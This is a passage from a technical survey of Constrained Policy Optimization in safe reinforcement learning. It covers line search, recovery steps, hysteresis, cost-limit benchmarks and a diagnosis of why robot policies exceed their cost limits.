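The step computed from the dual satisfies only a linear approximation of the cost limit and a quadratic approximation of the trust region. CPO therefore tests the candidate policy on the recorded data before accepting it, and shortens the step if a test fails. When no step in the trust region appears to meet the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers cost as far as possible and ignores reward.

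### The backtracking line search

A backtracking line search starts with the full step x and then tries ηx for smaller and smaller η. OmniSafe shortens the step by a fifth after each failure. After 20 failures, the last at 1.4% of the full length, it leaves the policy unchanged. For each length, the program loads the candidate parameters into the policy network and runs the batch's recorded states through it. It then computes the average KL divergence, the surrogate return and the change in surrogate cost,

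1/(1 − γ) · (1/N) Σ ( π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) − 1 ) Â_C.

The tests depend on whether the current policy is within its limit:

| Quantity | Policy within its limit | Policy over its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | at most δ | at most δ |
| Change in surrogate cost | at most −c | at most 0 |
| Change in surrogate return | at least 0 | no test |

The tests compute these quantities from the candidate network itself, so they catch errors in the linear and quadratic approximations. For the introduction's one-parameter policy at θ = 6, the full step overshoots the trust-region radius of 0.01. Three cuts shorten the step to about half its original length and reduce the divergence to 0.007, which is within the radius.

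The rule in the right-hand column is looser than the one in the CPO paper by Achiam and colleagues, where the line search enforces the surrogate cost limit itself. That stricter rule can prevent a policy over its limit from moving at all. In the two-parameter example with c = 0.6, the full step (−0.6, 0.8) only just reaches the limit, so every shorter step leaves the policy over it. If the full step fails the divergence test, the strict rule rejects every step length. The strict rule would also reject every recovery step. Requiring only that cost does not rise avoids both problems.

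OmniSafe's cost units are mismatched, so its cost test almost never rejects a step when the policy's cost is 3 under its limit. When the divergence is infinite or undefined, the code also retries the same step length until it runs out of tries, even though a shorter step might have passed.

A candidate policy can pass every test and still exceed the limit, because the tests take place before anyone has run it. The candidate in the two-decision process would pass and still exceed the limit, because the surrogate underestimates its cost.

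The tests also reuse the batch that produced the step, so they repeat its sampling errors. In the two-parameter example, the true cost gradient is (1, 0). If the policy is exactly at its limit and the batch gives an estimated gradient of (1, −0.5), CPO proposes the step (0.45, 0.89), which leaves the estimated cost unchanged but raises the true cost by 0.45. The line search evaluates this step with the same faulty cost advantages and accepts it. Setting some runs aside for the test would expose the error but leave fewer runs for estimating the gradients.

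The check also doesn't detect an error in c. If the average episode cost has a standard error of 4.6, as in the earlier example with 30 episodes, a policy that appears to be 3 under its limit has about a one in four chance of already being over it. The next batch provides the first real measurement of the new policy's cost, and the robot incurs that cost while collecting the batch.

### The recovery step

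If c > 0 and c²/s ≥ 2δ, no step in the trust region brings the predicted cost below the limit. The best that remains is to get as close as possible:

minimize c + b·x subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Agnihotri and colleagues derive the solution with a single multiplier λ on the trust region. Setting the derivative of b·x + λ(½xᵀHx − δ) to zero gives x = −H⁻¹b/λ. A longer step in this direction always lowers the predicted cost further, so the best step reaches the edge of the trust region, where s/(2λ²) = δ. Solving for λ gives √(s/(2δ)), and the recovery step is

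x = −√( 2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) H⁻¹b.

This is the TRPO step with −b in place of g.

In the two-parameter example, s and 2δ are both 1, so the recovery step is (−1, 0). This step leaves a policy with c = 1.2 still 0.2 over its limit and lowers its predicted return by 1. A step within the trust region can now meet the limit, so if the gradients have not changed, the next update is an ordinary CPO step of (−0.2, 0.98). That step removes the remaining excess and raises the predicted return by 0.78.

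Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction as a limiting case of the ordinary step. In the example, the ordinary step turns towards (−1, 0) as c rises towards 1, so the step does not jump when the algorithm switches to recovery.

Other algorithms take reward into account during recovery. Agnihotri and colleagues add the reward gradient to the recovery step in ACPO, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* explains that the aim is to stay as close as possible to the current policy's return. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) seeks the direction that lowers cost most without lowering reward. In the example this would be (−0.71, 0.71), which keeps the predicted return unchanged but leaves the policy 0.49 over its limit instead of 0.2. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra time over the limit does.

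When there is more than one constraint, recovery needs an order of priority. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* limits both the average cost and a stricter measure that accounts for the cost's spread. If no policy in the trust region can meet the limit on the average cost, the algorithm lowers the average cost first. If only the stricter limit cannot be met, it lowers the stricter measure while keeping the average cost within its limit.

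### Switching back and forth at the limit

A policy slightly over its limit does not need a recovery step, since in the example an ordinary step can correct any excess below 1. Still, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy cost advantages and to the constraint having no influence until the policy is close to the limit.

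The oscillation is worst in a program that has only two kinds of update, a full TRPO step below the limit and a recovery step above it. OmniSafe behaves almost like this because its units are mismatched. In the two-parameter example with constant gradients, such a program switches irregularly between the steps (0.71, 0.71) and (−1, 0). In the long run, 41% of its policies are over the limit, by 0.35 on average, and it gains 0.41 in return per update. The exact solution stays on the limit and gains 1 per update.

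Hysteresis reduces the switching by using two thresholds. Once a policy exceeds its limit, the algorithm continues recovery until cost falls below a lower threshold, then resumes improving reward. If the limit in the example is 5 and the lower threshold is 4, each recovery takes two steps instead of one, and the share of policies over the limit falls to 21%. The average gain stays at 0.41, but only because the gradients are constant here.

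*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* already had such a threshold, called the lower switch cost. Milosevic and colleagues set theirs at 80% of the limit in C-TRPO, an algorithm that builds the cost limit into the shape of the trust region. They found that without hysteresis, a policy that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the limit. Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, indicate that the reshaped trust region and the hysteresis each reduce violations. If the limit is zero, however, their threshold is also zero and has no effect.

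### How recovery can trap a policy

A limit of zero is the natural choice for a robot that must never enter a hazard. Wagner and colleagues argue that with this limit, CPO may spend much of its training in recovery and end up with a policy that is fairly safe but earns little. They demonstrate this on a small deterministic process with two decisions. The passage process from earlier has the same cost structure, and it has the same problem if the free route earns a reward of 1. If p is again the probability of entering and q the probability of taking the costly shortcut, the return is 0.9p(1 − q) and the cost return is 0.9pq. The best safe policy always enters and never takes the shortcut, for a return of 0.9.

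Their argument uses an ideal version of CPO that has the true cost of every candidate policy. They put the old policy first in the KL divergence, which makes the divergence infinite for any candidate that gives zero probability to an action the old policy might take. Neither p nor q can therefore reach zero, so the cost stays above zero and every update is a recovery step.

No recovery step raises p. If one did, restoring the old p while keeping the new q would give a policy with a smaller divergence and a lower cost, so the step would not be the one that lowers cost most.

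If p and q both start at 0.5, a long series of small recovery steps moves q towards 0 and lowers p to 0.35, where it stays. The policy is then almost perfectly safe, but its return is 0.31, about a third of what a safe policy could achieve. If q starts at 0.9 instead, p ends at 0.11. The robot learns to avoid the passage more when it is more dangerous at first, and keeps avoiding it even after learning to cross safely.

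The linearized update can let the policy escape once q is small, because a step that removes all the predicted cost then fits inside the trust region. At p = 0.35 and q = 0.01, with δ = 0.01, CPO's proposed step raises p to 0.57 and lowers q to 0.002, which would also reduce the true cost. The policy escapes only if the line search accepts the step. Any candidate with a higher p and a positive q has a surrogate cost above zero, so the strict rule in the CPO paper rejects this step at every length. The looser rule, which requires only that cost not rise, accepts it after the line search shortens it once.

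### Requiring only part of the possible reduction

SB-TRPO handles recovery in its regular update rather than in a separate phase. Each update first finds the largest cost reduction that any policy in the trust region could achieve. It then maximizes return among the policies that achieve at least a fraction β of that reduction. Setting β = 1 gives pure recovery, while a lower β leaves room to improve reward. Wagner and colleagues call β the safety bias and use 0.75 in their main experiments.

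The practical version mixes two steps, the TRPO step x_r and the recovery step x_c:

x = (1 − μ) x_r + μ x_c,
μ = max( 0, (b·x_r − β b·x_c) / (b·x_r − b·x_c) ).

Here μ is the smallest weight on the recovery step that gives the required reduction in predicted cost. In the two-parameter example, x_r = (0.71, 0.71) and x_c = (−1, 0), so β = 0.75 gives μ = 0.85 and x = (−0.75, 0.10). Predicted cost falls by 0.75 and predicted return by 0.65, instead of 1 each. The formula does not include the excess c, so the step is the same however far the policy is from any limit.

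In the passage process, at p = 0.35 and q = 0.01, the mixed step raises p to 0.40 and lowers q almost to zero. The robot starts using the passage again while its cost is still falling.

Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal update converges to the lowest achievable cost for any β above 0. If β is also below 1, the return converges to the highest return possible among lowest-cost policies. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact costs and returns, and an exact solution to every update over all possible policies. It does not bound the cost that the robot incurs before convergence.

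With exact gradients, a short enough mixed step lowers cost whenever b is not zero. It also avoids lowering the return if β is below 1 and g·x_c is not negative, meaning the recovery step alone would not reduce the predicted return. The two-parameter example fails the condition on g·x_c, which is −1 there.

### Results with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Five were navigation tasks at the hardest level, in which a simulated point robot or car runs in a circle, pushes a box or drives to a goal. The other two rewarded a hopping and a swimming robot for moving forward and penalized excessive speed. Every algorithm trained for 20 million steps with each of five random seeds. The ten other algorithms had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode, and the share of episodes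 with no cost.

| Task | Reward, CPO | Reward, SB-TRPO | Cost, CPO | Cost, SB-TRPO | Violation-free, CPO | Violation-free, SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 | 7.5 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 99% | 99% |
| Point Push | −1.6 | 0.43 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 77% | 79% |
| Car Push | −1.4 | 0.53 | 4.2 | 14 | 93% | 71% |
| Point Goal | −1.5 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 18 | 86% | 68% |
| Car Goal | −0.89 | 2.1 | 13 | 18 | 82% | 66% |
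| Hopper Velocity | 880 | 860 | 0 | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Swimmer Velocity | −3.8 | 49 | 0.016 | 0.87 | 99% | 98% |

SB-TRPO's clearest success is on Car Circle, where it got almost eight times CPO's reward with the same share of violation-free episodes. In videos of this task, the CPO policies moved back and forth near the centre instead of circling.

CPO was safer than SB-TRPO on Point Goal and Car Goal, with more violation-free episodes and a lower average cost, but its reward was negative. These tasks reward movement towards the goal and penalize movement away from it, so a robot that stood still would earn roughly zero. In the Car Goal videos, CPO's policies keep away from the area that contains the goal and the hazards, much as the robot in the passage process learns to stay outside. SB-TRPO's policies entered the area, and about a third of their episodes incurred some cost. Neither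 result is acceptable for someone who needs zero cost.

Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient. An angle above 90° means the step lowers the predicted return. On Car Circle, CPO's angles were mostly around 90° or more, while SB-TRPO's were mostly between 60° and 70°. Wagner and colleagues take this as a sign that CPO spent considerable time in recovery. The evidence is indirect, because an ordinary CPO step can also lower the return when it has to bring a policy back to its limit, as at c = 0.8 in the worked example.

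SB-TRPO and CPO ran under different conditions. SB-TRPO used 50 conjugate gradient iterations, damping of 0.02 and up to 100 line-search tries, while CPO used 15, 0.1 and 15. Wagner and colleagues chose β after a small search, but left the other algorithms at their library's default settings. SB-TRPO also estimated advantages without a critic. Adding critics at the same β cut its share of violation-free episodes on Point Goal from 68% to 51%, although raising β to 0.8 restored it. These differences could explain some of SB-TRPO's better results, but probably not CPO's negative rewards on five of the seven tasks.

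The results are much less informative about positive limits. With a limit of zero, a single contact with a hazard puts the policy over its limit, so CPO has few chances to improve reward. With a positive limit, it can return to ordinary updates as soon as the limit is within reach. When Wagner and colleagues raised CPO's limit to 15, its reward recovered on three of four tasks. Average reward, with every episode that had a violation counted as zero, rose from −1.3 to 0.29 on Point Goal, from −1.2 to 0.24 on Point Push and from 0.96 to 8.3 on Car Circle. On the fourth task, which involved swimming, almost every episode had a violation at the higher limit.

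Wagner and colleagues consider this a poor trade, because the share of violation-free episodes fell on all four tasks, to 69% on Point Goal and 54% on Car Circle. They are right if the requirement is zero cost. If a designer can accept an average cost of 15, some violations are allowed, and the average cost is the right figure to compare. SB-TRPO cannot use such an allowance and would keep giving up reward to push cost below it. Its mixed step could replace CPO's recovery step for policies over a positive limit, but the benchmark did not include that combination.

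## Measuring whether the cost limit held

CPO's guarantee is too loose to show that a robot stayed within its cost limit, so researchers have to measure the costs. They estimate the current policy's cost return from each batch and plot the estimates over training as a cost curve. There are several ways to reduce this curve to a single number, and the choice can change which algorithm looks safest.

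### Four measures and two cost curves

The final cost is the average over the last few iterations, so it describes the policy a designer would deploy. The size of the violation is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The cost rate is the total cost of training divided by the total number of time steps. Cost regret adds up the excess in every iteration:

Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

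Suppose two robots train for 100 iterations with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, and both average a cost of 24 over training. The first has a cost of 24 in every iteration. The second finds a fast route through the hazard and has a cost of 204 in iterations 11 to 20 and 4 in all the others.

| Measure | Steady robot | Spiking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 24 | 4 |
| Size of violation | 0 | 0 |
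| Cost rate | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Cost regret | 0 | 1,790 |

The second robot looks six times safer than the first when judged by final cost. Both have the same violation size and cost rate. Only cost regret shows that the second robot spent ten iterations at eight times its limit.

How much this matters depends on what the cost represents. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which they call a measure of safety regret, because equal total costs usually mean equal amounts of harm. That is true if each step in the hazard scratches the robot's paint. But if the limit is the amount of heat the motors can shed in one episode, the first robot never overheats and the second burns out. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings is worse than a steady run with the same cost rate. They also note that the average over a very long run can hide a bad start.

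Cost regret doesn't distinguish between costs at or below the limit. It is zero for a robot that always has a cost of 5 and for one that enters the hazard five times as often and always has a cost of 25. It also adds up small and large excesses alike, so 1,790 iterations at a cost of 26 would give the same total as the second robot's spike. Also reporting the highest cost of any iteration would separate these cases.

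Sampling noise inflates cost regret too, because overestimates add to the sum but underestimates don't subtract from it. In the earlier example, with 30 episodes per batch and a standard error of 4.6, a policy exactly at its limit appears to gain about 1.8 of regret per iteration, or about 600 over 10 million steps (333 batches).

### CPO's first experiments

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues compared whole cost curves by eye on two tasks, Circle and Gather. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a circle with a radius of 10 or 15, but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip that extends 2.5 or 3 to either side of the centre. Gather is the task with apples and bombs, where each apple earns 10. A point robot and a four-legged "ant" trained on both tasks, and a humanoid trained only on Circle. The point robot had five random seeds per task, and the others had ten.

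Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limit in these tasks, so the limits restricted what the robots could do. CPO kept the plotted cost close to the limit in all five combinations, and almost exactly at it for the point robots. The Lagrangian method, which Achiam and colleagues call primal-dual optimization, usually ended within the limit but often over- or under-corrected on the way, as in the ant's cost spike. The fixed penalties described earlier did worse, leaving the ant either far over its limit or with no reward.

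However, most of the 2017 cost curves plot an enlarged cost, which is the true cost plus the learned prediction of danger mentioned earlier. The main curves show this cost because it is the one CPO constrained, except in the point robot's Gather task. The addition is never negative, so the true cost was at or below the plotted one, and a curve slightly above the limit could belong to a safe policy. The curves are good evidence that CPO can hold a quantity near a chosen value, but weaker evidence about how much of the true allowance the robots used.

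### The Safety Gym results

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym. A point robot, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with either a moderate or a high density of hazards. The layout changed randomly each episode. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and each algorithm trained with three seeds per environment.

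Ray and colleagues compared each algorithm with unconstrained PPO, a widely used relative of TRPO that needs only ordinary gradient steps. They divided the algorithm's return by PPO's return, and its excess over the cost limit by PPO's excess. The second ratio, the violation, is 0 if the final policy met the limit and 1 if it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
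|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed about half of TRPO's excess cost and kept 72% of TRPO's return. TRPO-Lagrangian removed 98% of the excess but kept only 30% of the return. Ray and colleagues count any policy that breaks the limit as worse than any that meets it, so the Lagrangian methods clearly ranked best.

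The averages conceal a large difference between robots:

| Robot | Return, CPO | Violation, CPO | Return, TRPO-Lagrangian | Violation, TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

The Doggo robot accounts for 60% of CPO's average violation. With this robot, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which was trained without the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit but earned 5% of PPO's return, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. Ranking the Lagrangian methods above CPO is correct if the limit is a firm requirement, but neither had learned to do the task safely.

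Dividing by PPO's excess can also mislead. CPO's normalized violation was 0.757 in the environments with fewer hazards and 0.428 in the denser ones, which makes CPO look safer where there were more hazards. This is probably because PPO's own cost rises sharply in the denser environments, so the same excess becomes a smaller fraction of PPO's. The ratios are suitable for comparing algorithms within one set of environments, but not for comparing results between sets.

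Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors and noted that their result contradicted the 2017 paper. They did not test this explanation by removing one source of error at a time, and the two studies also differed in several other ways.

The most obvious difference from the 2017 experiments is that the Safety Gym experiments left out the enlarged cost, which had given CPO a margin of safety and a smoother signal to learn from. The environments were also harder. In Circle, the unsafe area is always in the same place, whereas a Safety Gym robot has to recognize hazards in a new layout every time.

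Batches also contained fewer episodes, only 30 for the point and car robots. Small batches are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the 2017 humanoid stayed near its limit with just 50 episodes per batch.

The Lagrangian methods may have improved too. Achiam and colleagues had tried two learning rates for the multiplier. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand, but warned that their tuning did not show the best that any of the algorithms could do.

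### CPO in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In newer studies, CPO still tends to do worse than Lagrangian methods on final cost, but the gap is much smaller than in 2019. The most useful of these is the June 2026 paper by Belouadah and colleagues, which introduced CSPO, the Lagrangian method with an added correction for policies that exceed their cost limit. They tested twelve algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They again set the limit at 25 and trained every algorithm for 10 million steps with five seeds.

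The table shows seven of the tasks. In the first three, the robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for excessive speed. The figures cover the last fifth of training and are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Return, CPO | Cost, CPO | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, CSPO | Cost, CSPO |
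|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 3,134 | 24.3 ± 1.7 | 3,232 | 24.5 ± 0.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 | 18.3 ± 2.9 | 6,415 | 25.5 ± 0.7 | 6,497 | 18.0 ± 3.1 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 607 | 22.6 ± 7.1 | 1,692 | 7.1 ± 6.1 |
| Car Button | 0.85 | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 0.52 | 25.8 ± 2.2 | 0.70 | 23.4 ± 0.8 |
| Car Goal | 26.7 | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 27.7 | 26.8 ± 2.0 | 27.1 | 24.0 ± 0.4 |
| Point Button | 7.0 | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 9.1 | 24.1 ± 4.7 | 10.2 | 24.4 ± 0.3 |
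| Point Goal | 22.6 | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 21.8 | 22.0 ± 1.6 | 23.8 | 23.7 ± 0.4 |

CPO finished over the limit on four of these tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on three. On Car Button, Car Goal and Point Goal, CPO's excess is larger than the uncertainty. PPO-Lagrangian's three excesses are all small enough to be noise, although it clearly exceeded the limit on another task, Swimmer, with a cost of 30.5. Across the seven tasks in the table, CPO's average excess was 2.2, about 5 times PPO-Lagrangian's 0.4. In Safety Gym it was 23 times as large. Neither method is ahead on returns any longer, since CPO's was higher on three tasks and PPO-Lagrangian's on four.

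CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks. On the four navigation tasks, it also had the highest return of any method that stayed within the limit. CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian when its correction is set to zero, so the difference between their results is good evidence that the correction helps, although Belouadah and colleagues chose the correction's strength separately for navigation and locomotion.

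They also introduced measures of how training recovers from a violation. Time to safety is the number of iterations from the start of a violation until cost is back within the limit. It averaged 3.1 for CSPO and 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal, and 2.3 and 20.7 on Hopper. CSPO was the fastest of six methods on six of the nine tasks, but this comparison leaves out CPO. Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it, and for CSPO it was close to 1 on most tasks. Violation frequency is the share of iterations over the limit after the first 30% of training. The spiking robot in the invented example would have a violation frequency of zero, because its spike ended at iteration 20 of 100.

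*KFCPO* reports worse results for both older approaches. After 1 million steps with three seeds, CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four navigation tasks tested, and PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded it on three. On Point Goal, CPO had the highest reward of any method, with a cost of 28.05. But a million steps may be too few for a fair judgment. *SGPC* (2026) compared CPO with algorithms that reuse old data and found that CPO was still improving on several tasks when training ended.

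CPO looks far worse when measured by the percentage of episodes that violate the constraint. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports this percentage averaged over five seeds. CPO violated the constraint in 50% of episodes on Point Goal, 47% on Car Goal, 5% with Doggo and 26% with a racing car, compared with 47%, 48%, 3% and 18% for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO had the higher return on every task except Car Goal.

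CPO can keep average cost within the limit and still have a violation rate near 50%. If a violation is an episode whose cost exceeds the limit, a policy whose average cost equals the limit will violate it in about half of its episodes, provided costs are spread evenly around the average. Hao and colleagues' algorithm is designed to reduce the risk of any violation, and it had a 5% violation rate on Point Goal with a slightly higher return than CPO. That is a much better result for a designer who needs most individual episodes to be safe.

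Hao and colleagues also tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on a braking task in which a car must stop before an obstacle. CPO stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, although its driving cost was on average 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian failed from at least one position.

Cost regret also weakens the case for Lagrangian methods. In the C-TRPO benchmark, Milosevic and colleagues found that TRPO-Lagrangian was safe at the end of training, while CPO was not. But TRPO-Lagrangian had notably higher cost regret than the other methods that ended safely, because its cost oscillated more around the limit. The 2019 ranking is therefore more useful to someone who trains in simulation and deploys only the final policy than to someone who trains a robot in a real yard. It also does not apply to a cost limit of zero, where CPO's main problem was lost reward.

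The comparisons in the CSPO and KFCPO papers both used OmniSafe's version of CPO, which has mismatched cost units. An implementation with consistent units might do better. This mismatch cannot explain the Safety Gym results, which are four years older than OmniSafe.

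## Finding out why the limit was broken

Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations in Safety Gym to approximation errors, which can come from several sources. A designer needs to know which source caused the violations, because the remedies differ. Shorter steps help if the surrogate is inaccurate, and larger batches help if the estimates are noisy, but neither corrects a critic that consistently underestimates cost.

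| Source of error | How it raises cost | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in visited states | The new policy reaches costly states that have little weight in the old data | Predicted against measured cost; a smaller δ | Small calculated examples |
| Linearization of cost | b·x misses the curvature of the surrogate | b·x against the surrogate for the new network, same batch | Measured, and small |
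| Quadratic KL | A step can go beyond δ, which enlarges the other errors | ½xᵀHx against the actual average KL | Measured, and on the safe side |
| Inexact Fisher solves | The step points in the wrong direction | More conjugate gradient iterations | Measured on one task |
| Sampling noise in c | A policy over its limit passes as feasible | Many more episodes with the same policy | Follows from statistics |
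| Sampling noise in b | The step relies on savings that do not exist | The surrogate on a held-out batch | Tested with smaller batches |
| Critic bias | Dangerous states look cheap | Critic predictions against observed cost totals | Bias measured, its effect less certain |
| Sparse costs | The batch holds little information about danger | Number of episodes with any cost | Inferred |

### Comparing predicted and measured cost

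Suppose a robot has a measured cost of 22 and a limit of 25, and CPO proposes a step that should bring its cost to exactly 25. The new policy turns out to cost 28.5. A few intermediate calculations can divide the excess among its causes, as in these invented figures:

| How one obtains the new policy's cost | Cost | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 25.0 | – |
| Surrogate for the new network, same batch | 25.3 | Linearization |
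| Surrogate on a held-out batch from the old policy | 26.5 | Sampling noise in b |
| The same, with advantages from observed costs (λ = 1) | 27.3 | Critic bias |
| Runs of the new policy | 28.5 | Shift in visited states |

The middle three rows add a predicted change to the same starting cost of 22. Any error in that 22 therefore appears only in the last row, along with the noise in the new measurement.

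This noise makes a single update nearly useless for diagnosis. If each measured cost has a standard error of 7.3, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 10. But most of the noise cancels over consecutive updates, because a batch that overestimates a policy's cost makes one update look worse than predicted and the next look better by the same amount. After 20 updates, the average gap between predicted and measured cost has a standard error of about 0.5 from this source, so a persistent excess of 2 would stand out.

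Repeating the comparison with a quarter of the usual δ halves the step length, which helps separate the causes further. Errors from state shift and linearization fall to a quarter, because they are roughly proportional to the square of the step length. The error caused by a wrong b, whether from noise or a biased critic, falls only by half, and the error caused by a wrong c stays the same. Since training at half the step length takes about twice as many updates, a smaller δ reduces the total error from state shift but does little to reduce the total error from a faulty gradient.

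### Linearization, KL and the Fisher matrix

Wagner and colleagues measured two of these errors for SB-TRPO, the algorithm that requires only a fraction of the possible cost reduction. They compared the predicted changes in surrogate reward, surrogate cost and KL divergence with the actual changes after the step. The cost predictions were accurate. Reward rose more than predicted, and the true divergence was smaller than its quadratic approximation, so the steps were shorter than the trust region allowed.

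These results make linearization an unlikely cause of large violations, at least for SB-TRPO's steps. The approximation is not always conservative, though. For the one-parameter policy from the introduction, it underestimated the KL divergence, which was several times the radius. Wagner and colleagues conclude more broadly that their approximations are conservative, but they used the same samples for the predicted and actual changes, so the histograms cannot show the effects of state shift, sampling noise or critic bias.

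Removing the line search is another test of the linear and quadratic approximations. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO, 2020) runs this test on CPO with δ = 0.01 and five runs per task. Without the line search, rewards varied more between runs, especially for the point robot in Circle, but policies met their limits slightly sooner. So the errors a line search can catch were probably not the main cause of violations on those tasks.

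The same paper contains a clear test of inexact Fisher solves. On the Grid traffic task, PCPO violated its limit more than unconstrained TRPO. The Fisher matrix was ill-conditioned (its largest eigenvalue was far greater than its smallest), and ten conjugate gradient iterations gave a poor approximation to H⁻¹b. Twenty iterations reduced both the approximation error and the violations. This is good evidence that inexact solves caused the violations, though only for one algorithm on one task.

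For CPO, the damage depends on how the code computes r = gᵀH⁻¹b, which the dual needs. Let u and v be the computed approximations to H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. The code can compute r as either b·u or g·v. These are equal if the solves are exact, so comparing them checks the solver with almost no extra computation.

If g·v and b·u differ, b·u is the safer choice. In the earlier conjugate gradient example, H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, g = (1, 1), and one iteration gives u = (1.98, 1.98). If b = (1, 0), then v = (1, 0). With δ = 0.5 and the policy exactly at its limit, using g·v = 1 gives the step (0.57, 1.15), which raises the predicted cost by 0.57 instead of leaving it unchanged. Using b·u = 1.98 gives (0, 10), which happens to be the exact solution. In general, b·u keeps the linear prediction at the limit however inaccurate the solve is, because the same u appears in the step. The direction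 may still be inefficient, and the step may miss the edge of the trust region.

### How often a policy over its limit passes as feasible

A batch of 30,000 steps holds 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of the batch average is 40/√30 ≈ 7.3, almost a third of a limit of 25. Costs would vary this much if, for example, 28% of episodes cost 89 and the rest cost nothing, which gives an average of about 25.

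A policy whose true cost is 30 passes as feasible if its batch average is 25 or less, which is 0.68 standard errors below the truth. With a normal distribution, that happens 25% of the time. The table gives the probability for other costs and batch sizes:

| True cost | 30 episodes | 120 episodes | 480 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 45% | 39% | 29% |
| 30 | 25% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 35 | 9% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
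| 40 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Each update would need about 175 episodes, or 175,000 steps, to have at least a 95% chance of detecting a policy with a cost of 30. Costs slightly over the limit are hard to detect at any practical batch size.

This measurement noise also affects the policies' true costs, because CPO solves for a new Lagrange multiplier from each batch. If a policy is exactly at its limit of 25 but the batch average is 18, the next policy may have a true cost of 32. If the trust region never prevents such corrections and the predictions are accurate, true costs scatter around the limit with a standard deviation of 7.3. Half of all policies then exceed the limit, by 5.8 on average, even though the average cost over training is exactly 25. A training average above the limit points to a systematic error rather than noise.

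### Noise in the cost gradient

Random errors in b do not cancel over many updates, because the optimizer exploits them. In a three-parameter example, let H be the identity matrix, δ = 0.5 and g = (1, 1, 0). Only the first parameter really affects cost, so the true b is (1, 0, 0), and the policy is exactly at its limit. Suppose noise makes the estimate (1, 0, 2). CPO then proposes the step

x = (0.60, 0.75, −0.30).

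The true cost rises by 0.60, but the estimated cost does not change because the reduction in the third parameter appears to offset the increase in the first. The third parameter actually has no effect. A TRPO step that ignored cost would have raised it by 0.71, so the cost limit reduced the increase by only 0.11. If the error has the opposite sign, CPO raises the third parameter instead and the true cost still rises by 0.60.

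The line search accepts this step, as it did in the earlier example of a noisy b. But on an independent batch from the old policy, the predicted increase averages 0.60, as it should. Quadrupling the batch would typically halve the error in b, which would reduce the true increase to 0.41.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* tests sampling noise by cutting the batch to 500 steps per update, 1% of its usual size. The smaller batch made reward and cost fluctuate more for both CPO and PCPO, though PCPO still earned more reward and met its limits better than CPO. The experiment changes the noise in c, b, g and H together, so it does not show which estimate matters most.

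### When most batches contain no cost

Sparse costs are an extreme case of sampling noise. Suppose that in 3% of its episodes, a robot gets stuck in a hazard for the whole episode, at a cost of 1,000. Its expected cost is 30, but 40% of 30-episode batches contain none of these episodes, so the policy appears to have a cost of zero. If the advantages come only from observed costs, the estimate of b is also zero, and CPO takes a full TRPO step towards more reward with no information about the hazard.

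No algorithm in Wagner and colleagues' comparison came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks, which they attribute partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients. In these tasks, a robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so the batch contains no information about near misses. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the failure of every method and did not test it by varying the batch size or making the costs denser.

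The 2017 CPO experiments come closer to a test. Achiam and colleagues ran CPO with and without adding a learned prediction of danger to the cost. Adding the prediction almost entirely made up for CPO's approximation errors, though CPO still came close to its true limit without it. However, the prediction both gave the robot an earlier warning and tightened the limit, so the improvement cannot be credited to denser costs alone.

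### Why a cost critic may predict too little

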